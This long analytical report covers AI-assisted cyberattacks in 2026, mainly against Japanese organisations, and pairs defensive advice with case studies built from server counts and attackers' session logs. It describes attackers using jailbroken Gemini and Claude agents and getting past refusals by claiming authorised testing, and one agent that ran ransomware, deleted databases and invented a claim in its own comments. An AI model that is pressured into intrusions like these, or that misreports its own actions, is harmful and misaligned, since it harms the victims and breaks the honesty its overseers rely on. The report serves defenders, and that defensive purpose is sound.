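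The choice of targets also suggests that attackers were trying almost any site. The affected sites included a library catalogue, a booking page for a sightseeing train and a system for ticket refunds. In 11 of the 81 cases, only names, contact details and similar information were at risk, and these are hard to sell on their own.

### What organisations can do

The first step is to find exposed systems, because an organisation can't protect a server it has forgotten. The joint review recommends listing every public website and app, what each connects to, and how much personal data it holds. The organisation can then take offline whatever doesn't need to be public, such as an old campaign site or a router's administration page. Taking a system offline also protects against flaws nobody has discovered yet.

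Trend Micro has a commercial interest in this advice. From 1 December, its TrendAI division is helping the insurer Sompo Japan offer cyber insurance customers attack surface management, which looks for exposed systems from the outside, according to クラウド Watch's *損保ジャパン・SOMPOリスク・TrendAIが連携、損保ジャパンのサイバー保険契約者にASMを提供* (2026). Sompo Japan's involvement is mildly reassuring because it has to pay when a customer suffers an insured breach, though the service may also help it sell policies.

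Default passwords need changing because an attacker who has one can log in even if the system is fully patched. Administrators should also require a second check at login and remove passwords and access keys from files that an attacker might obtain. The reviewers found that some attackers had extracted API keys from phone apps and used them to make requests that looked legitimate. Leaked passwords can be just as dangerous as default ones. 春夏冬 reports that JPCERT/CC dealt with a leak of FortiGate login details that included more than 10,000 entries related to Japan, and that JPCERT/CC notified the organisations individually.

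It is important to patch promptly because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Edge devices deserve priority because they face the internet directly and often lead to an internal network. No manufacturer will issue a patch for a mistake in an organisation's own website, so someone has to test the site, including the administration pages that testers often leave out, and make sure the server itself checks each user's permissions.

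Organisations should also limit what a web server can reach. TrendAI warns that a breach of a public web server can spread to the databases and other systems behind it. The National Cybersecurity Office found that attackers searched for databases once inside and took personal data fairly quickly. An attacker who breaches a booking site gets much less data if the site can read only current bookings rather than ten years of customer records. Limiting access reduces the damage even when every earlier precaution has failed, and deleting old records reduces it further.

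Finally, defenders need to watch for unusual behaviour as well as known malicious files. Security software often recognises files from earlier attacks, but a language model can write a slightly different script for each new one. Lists of bad internet addresses have a similar weakness, since the attacker that Cyber Security Cloud observed kept switching between hundreds of addresses. Blocking foreign addresses is not enough either, because attacks from addresses in Japan rose about 3.5-fold in the same company's figures, according to 今井 (2026), in *1秒に約135回のサイバー攻撃を検知！ 3カ月で約10.7億件、日本発の攻撃は約3.5倍【CSC調べ】*.

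The joint review suggests checking at least the past month's logs for bursts of errors, requests for pages that do not exist, ordinary users reaching administrative functions, and unusually heavy database use. It also recommends looking for many requests from a single address. That check would probably have missed Cyber Security Cloud's attacker, so it is better to count similar requests across all addresses.

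### When attackers can try thousands of targets

If one organisation in 100 has a weakness that an AI agent can find, an attacker who tries 20 organisations has about an 18% chance of finding at least one, while an attacker who tries 2,000 should find about 20. The second attacker doesn't need to choose targets carefully, so being small or uninteresting offers much less protection than it used to.

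An organisation's monthly risk of a breach is roughly q × v, where q is the chance that an attacker examines the organisation and v is the chance that the attacker then finds a way in. AI mainly raises q, while the precautions above mainly lower v. If q rises fivefold, the organisation has to cut v by 80% to keep its risk the same. So even if the advice is familiar, organisations now have to follow it much more thoroughly.

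Many people doubt that even this is enough. Trend Micro argued in August that defences must work at machine speed to counter attacks that do. The Russian-speaking attacker whose logs it studied used AI to move his entire control system to a new server in six minutes. Shutting down such servers still works, but Trend Micro warns that it will work less well if attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond.

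The objection is right about measures that depend on reacting in time. An organisation that installs fixes once a month leaves a new flaw open for about 15 days on average. That was often good enough when attackers took months to reach a small company, but it is much riskier if they can try thousands of companies in a day. Automatic updates help, as does software that cuts off a user who suddenly downloads thousands of records. However, an update can break a website, and an automatic block can lock out a real customer.

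An attacker's speed matters much less for the other measures. Trying a default password faster doesn't help if the owner has changed it, and an agent can't break into a server that has been removed. Owners can also use AI agents to test their own sites, which is supposedly the purpose of CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, and they have only their own systems to check.

The usual advice would help least if attackers began using AI to find unknown flaws in shared software on a large scale, because there would be no fix to install. The analyst Ken Sajo told The Straits Times that AI attacks were still at an early stage and that more sophisticated ones would become more common. Taking unneeded systems offline and limiting what a web server can reach would probably help more against those attacks than faster patching.

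## Server counts and other cases from 2026

Three servers are too few to show how common each way of using AI is. Other evidence from 2026 includes a much larger count of servers, attackers' session logs, reports on individual intrusions and analysts' overviews. The count provides little detail, and the more detailed evidence again comes from a handful of attackers.

### The count of 1,000 servers

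JPCERT/CC began looking for servers behind AI-driven attacks in early October, with help from overseas security companies. By 14 November they had found about 1,000 suspected servers, and JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of them, according to The Straits Times. Most hosted an AI attack platform such as ARTEX, and they appeared to be searching for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files.

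Other investigators had found far fewer. GMO reported seven sets of infrastructure in October, and Team Cymru had seen CyberStrikeAI on 21 addresses early in the year. The difference is weak evidence of rapid growth, because Team Cymru was looking for a single tool and JPCERT/CC for several. Some growth is still likely, because tools like ARTEX became easier to get during the year.

The Straits Times does not explain how the investigators found the servers. They may have searched the internet for programs that identify themselves as a known attack platform, as Team Cymru did. That would explain how they found so many within six weeks.

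On 15 October, JPCERT/CC gave more detail about three servers whose files it had examined. The first held phone apps made for users outside Japan, with signs that the attacker had taken them apart and tested the APIs behind them for flaws. The second held more apps and software for analysing them. The third had no direct connection with the Japanese leaks, and its files suggested that an attacker had tried to get into internal networks and evade security software.

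JPCERT/CC said it had confirmed that attackers used AI to scan for known vulnerabilities and to attack through APIs. The files it described are weaker evidence of AI use than an agent platform would be, because people also reverse-engineer apps and write test scripts without AI. JPCERT/CC presumably had other evidence.

Attackers also used platforms other than ARTEX. On 23 October, JPCERT/CC updated its public warning to include attempted attacks with AI penetration testing platforms such as Cairn, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起*. These attackers also targeted the servers that distribute software updates within an organisation.

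The count is good evidence that AI attack platforms are widely installed, but it leaves out most of what we would need to know about how attackers use them:

1. Who runs them. One attacker can rent many servers, and GMO inferred that the attackers it studied set up a separate machine for each campaign. If every operator had seven, 1,000 servers would mean about 143 operators. Some may also be students or professional testers working with permission.
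2. How much the AI does. A platform may work through a list of targets alone, or pause for approval before every risky step.
3. Whether the attacks succeed. Even a very busy server may have broken into nothing.
4. How many attackers work in other ways. The count probably misses servers like those in Cases B and C.

The number also covers servers that had been online at some time since October. Attackers often rent a server only briefly, so there may never have been 1,000 running at once.

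### What session logs record

Session logs are the most direct evidence of who did what, because they record the commands an agent ran. The best-documented case is that of a Russian-speaking attacker known as "bandcampro", whose Gemini logs TrendAI obtained. TrendAI calls his campaign "Patriot Bait".

Across a month of logs, the AI's user contributed 11% of the text and the AI 89%. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes this in its summary as him doing just 11% of the work. It also says the AI produced twelve times as many words as he did, which does not quite match the percentages, since they give a ratio of about eight to one. TrendAI may have counted characters for one figure and words for the other.

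The amount of text in the logs is a poor measure of work. The instruction that started the move to a new control server was only a few words long, but it led to everything that followed. Choosing whom to attack may take one line, far less than the pages a routine program can fill. The logs also omit anything the attacker did without the agent.

Judging an AI agent by word count would make it look more useful when it makes mistakes, because it writes more text while fixing them. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that a substantial part of the logged sessions of the bulk emailer mentioned earlier consisted of the AI repairing problems its own changes had caused. A feature that lets email providers verify the sender was broken for the whole recorded period.

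TrendAI also estimated that the AI did 80% of the design, 100% of the programming and command execution, and 90% of the fault diagnosis. These figures are closer to what most readers would understand by "work", but TrendAI does not explain how it calculated them. The 100% figure is the easiest to believe, because a log shows who ran each command.

The new control server was running by 12:48, six minutes after the attacker gave his instruction. But when he came back from a break at 14:20, none of the hijacked computers had connected to it. At 15:12 the AI worked out that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic and told him to shut it down. He did, and by 15:22 all the computers had reconnected.

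The server took six minutes to set up, but the attacker did not have a working system for two hours and 40 minutes. The AI had written a guide to the old system beforehand. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) repeats the six-minute figure in its headline. Even the longer time is quick for someone who did none of the programming, though the system was small and controlled eight computers at one dental clinic.

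The model found a possible way into a company through stolen passwords, but the break-in failed because the conversation grew so long that it lost track of the task. The model also refused to build a program that would spread itself to as many computers as possible. When the attacker could not get around a refusal, he usually moved on to another task.

This attacker is also a rare example of one person using more AI over time. TrendAI's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* reports that he ran a political channel on the messaging app Telegram for five years and in September 2025 began to automate its content, along with fraud and password theft. His case is better evidence of a shift towards AI than three unrelated servers, although it covers only one person.

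Cisco Talos studied logs from many more attackers and found a similar division of work, in which people usually decided what they wanted and AI wrote the software. One person, who understood little about programming but seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs, had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected more as the purpose became clear, but by then it had already supplied the basic tool.

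Logs like these overrepresent attackers who rely heavily on AI, because those who only occasionally ask a chatbot a question are unlikely to leave a file for Talos to find.

### Two campaigns in Latin America

Trend Micro also drew on session logs to reconstruct SHADOW-AETHER-040, the campaign against governments and companies in Latin America. A person first used an ordinary scanner to find a weak server and set up a way in. Anthropic's Claude, running as an agent, could then work inside the victim's network, moving from one computer to another and in some cases stealing data.

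Trend Micro says in its introduction that AI agents carried out each stage, from getting in to taking data, but it describes a larger human role in its fuller account. The attacker treated the agent as an assistant, watched what it did and corrected it when it went off course. Someone who saw only the commands arriving at a victim's server could easily have called this attack autonomous.

The agent was particularly good at quickly spotting passwords or mistakes in program code, settings and logs that would take a person a long time to find, and at writing small programs as it needed them. Using these programs instead of well-known attack tools made the attack harder for security software to recognise.

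The agent often refused requests that mentioned a government body, and the attacker had to keep insisting that this was an authorised test. Sasaki notes that, according to the security company Gambit Security, the Mexican attacker also turned to ChatGPT when Claude refused. The refusals slowed the attacker but did not stop the campaign.

Some of the break-ins also failed because the agent found no way to get further into the network. Trend Micro attributes this to good security at those organisations and notes that AI cannot exploit a weakness that does not exist. This is useful support for its October claim about familiar weaknesses, because it comes from failed attacks as well as successful ones.

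The second campaign, SHADOW-AETHER-064, targeted financial institutions in Brazil from April 2026. Its scripts contained comments that read like an agent explaining its decisions, so Trend Micro concluded that an agent had written them during the attack. Trend Micro could not identify the model. The two campaigns used many of the same tools and connected an agent to a victim's network in a similar way, but one operator apparently spoke Spanish and the other Portuguese.

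Neither campaign fits neatly into TrendAI's three labels from October. In Case B, AI helped with plans and tools. The agent in SHADOW-AETHER-040 did far more, but a person supervised it throughout. The labels do not clearly cover an agent that carries out most of an intrusion while a person watches and corrects it, which may be a common way to work.

### The first ransomware attack run by an AI agent

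Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's data and demand money for the key. On 1 July the cloud security company Sysdig published what it considered the first documented case of an AI agent running such an attack from beginning to end. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent used a known flaw to break into a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. The agent collected passwords and keys there, then attacked a second server, which held a company's production database.

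On the second server the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It also deleted whole databases. The methods were old and included exploiting a login flaw from 2021 and using a default key the owner had never changed.

Clark's best evidence of automation is how the agent handled errors. After a login failed, it identified two possible causes, tested both and delivered a working fix within 31 seconds. A person could hardly read the error and write 15 lines of new code in that time. The agent's programs also contained comments explaining why it had chosen each target, which people rarely write in code they will use once. It sent more than 600 separate programs.

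This is strong evidence that no person was directing each step, but it does not rule out human help elsewhere. The agent logged in to the second server with an administrator's password, and Clark could not tell where it came from. A person may have supplied both the password and the target. Sysdig also could not see the agent's instructions, which could have been one general goal or a detailed plan.

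The first server may have been a decoy set up by researchers, because Clark refers to text that somebody had planted there for the agent to read. He describes the database server as a real production system.

The break-in worked much better than the extortion. The agent created a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere. According to Clark, the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. Being unable to return the data also makes it harder for a criminal to persuade later victims to pay.

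The Bitcoin payment address in the note is a well-known example from technical documentation, but it is also a live address that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Clark could not tell whether the model had copied it from its training data or the operator had chosen it. Trend Micro called it a placeholder that did not belong to the attacker.

The agent's own comments are not reliable evidence either. In one, the agent wrote that it had copied the data to another server before deleting it, but Sysdig found no sign of this. Trend Micro thinks the model probably made the claim up and advises investigators to treat such comments as leads to check. The same caution applies to the 19 reports in Case A.

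Trend Micro saw the attack as an early sign of what was possible rather than proof that it was profitable. It expects criminals to adopt agents slowly until one group shows that using them is profitable, and quickly after that.

The attacker soon fixed the problem with the key. Clark (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER evolves* on 20 July that the attacker had returned to the same Langflow server with purpose-built ransomware. This version protected each key so that the attacker could recover it later, and it targeted about 180 file types, including many that store AI models. The ransom note gave the same contact address as before, which is good evidence that the same operator was behind both attacks.

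The agent still had to improvise when the ransomware did not download as planned. It wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes to get the ransomware running outside the restricted environment the agent had broken into. But it no longer improvised the encryption. The second attack relied more on a finished tool, as conventional ransomware does, and that tool seems to have been prepared between the attacks. We don't know whether a person, a model or both fixed the key problem.

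If the Langflow server was a decoy, the second attack may have harmed nobody. Clark's figures of $75,000 to $500,000 for rebuilding an AI model are estimates of what such an attack could cost, not losses from this one.

### State-aligned groups

Most of these attackers appear to be after money or data to sell. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* instead covers the activity of government-aligned groups from January to June 2026. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", meaning skilled attackers who try to stay inside a network for a long time.

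The report describes three China-aligned attackers who used AI. Earth Krahang improved a published attack program so it could search for vulnerable websites on a large scale. Earth Naga developed malware by repeatedly asking a model for changes, and left some of the model's replies in the code. A third attacker, possibly Earth Lamia, used Claude Code as an agent against an organisation in Thailand. The agent scanned the internal network, collected passwords and tried them on other systems.

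The first two resemble Case C because AI helped make the tools. Only the Thai case involved an agent working by itself. TrendAI describes what the agent did inside the network but not how the attacker got in. TrendAI saw Russian and North Korean groups use AI in a more limited, supporting role.

TrendAI is not entirely consistent about what this means. Its introduction to the report says the China-aligned groups are "still in an exploratory phase", but also that AI is "no longer an experimental capability" for state-aligned attackers. Both could be true of different uses, since help with programming seems to have become routine for some groups while agents that act alone were still an experiment. The full report's conclusion supports this reading by telling defenders to expect "early use of AI agents".

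### Which work AI could expand

The other overview is Sasaki's May commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies. Sasaki's main job is at JPCERT/CC, and the commentary gives his own views, not the institute's. It focuses more on which part of attackers' work AI could expand than on how many attackers use AI.

Sasaki argues that attackers had automated the search for a way in long before language models existed. Many organisations use the same equipment, so one program can attack thousands of them. The work after a break-in was much harder to automate, because every internal network is different and an attacker has to explore it. That took experienced people, whose scarcity limited the number of sophisticated attacks.

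He therefore considers agents that can explore a network more important than agents that scan websites. His main example is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and approved important steps, while Claude explored networks, sorted stolen passwords and documented the work so that another operator could take over.

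By this argument, Case A seems somewhat less important than the number 44 suggests. The 19 reports show that the platform checked for weaknesses, a step that was already fairly easy to automate. There is no comparable evidence that it explored a victim's internal network. SHADOW-AETHER-040 and the Thai case are closer to what worries Sasaki, although each involved far fewer organisations than an ordinary scanner can reach.

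He also doubts that fluent Japanese matters much once attackers are inside a network, since they do not need it to take over computers there. Fluent Japanese can still help with fake login pages like those Case A could produce, but criminals were already automating phishing before AI.

Sasaki compares the possible change to the spread of ransomware after 2019, when gangs began renting their tools to less skilled criminals for a share of the profits. Attacks multiplied, and soon there were too few experts to investigate them. He fears a similar shortage if AI lets less experienced people run sophisticated intrusions.

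But he treats this as a risk and does not claim it has happened. Most of the uses Google had reported were limited, and the model in Anthropic's case had made false claims, so he thought it was still unclear how effective such attacks were. When a campaign targets many organisations, it is also more likely that one of them will notice it. He wrote before the agent-run ransomware attack and the autumn leaks in Japan, so some of his doubts may now be out of date.

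### How common full automation is

According to all of these sources, AI can now carry out long stretches of an attack but still fails in important ways. Agents lost track of their work, refused requests, invented results and got stuck in well-secured networks. The successful attacks mostly relied on known flaws or weak passwords, as in Trend Micro's three Japanese cases.

The server counts and the detailed cases differ much more on how common full automation is. If AI platforms usually work alone, the roughly 1,000 servers that have them would suggest that it is widespread. But the detailed cases suggest that the platforms often do not work alone. The Patriot Bait attacker kept talking to his agent for a month, and the SHADOW-AETHER-040 attacker corrected his agent. Of these cases, only the ransomware attack comes close to full automation, and even there a person may have supplied the target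 and a password.

Security companies have a reason to publish striking cases, so an unusually automated attack is more likely to get a report than an ordinary one. Even so, few of the reported attacks ran without a person closely involved, so full automation was probably still rare in the first half of 2026.

That may have changed by the autumn. The detailed cases date from July or earlier, while the server count began in October, after ARTEX had appeared. Ready-made platforms make it easier to run an agent unsupervised on a list of targets, and attackers may have started doing so in large numbers. But Ken Sajo of JPCERT/CC thought attackers were still at an early stage in their use of AI, according to a Kyodo News article that The Straits Times carried in November.

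The sources are also not fully independent of each other. Sasaki and Sajo both work at JPCERT/CC. Trend Micro published the Patriot Bait, SHADOW-AETHER and state-aligned studies as well as the October comparison. Joseph C Chen wrote the SHADOW-AETHER report, co-wrote the October comparison and is listed as an author on the Japanese version of the Patriot Bait study. His work is unusually detailed, but agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

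JPCERT/CC could probably do the most to settle the question. If it examined a random sample of, say, 50 of the servers it is tracking and read any saved conversations, it could estimate how often people stepped in. The sample would cover only servers with AI platforms, but it would provide evidence of how attackers use the software, while the current count only shows that it is installed.
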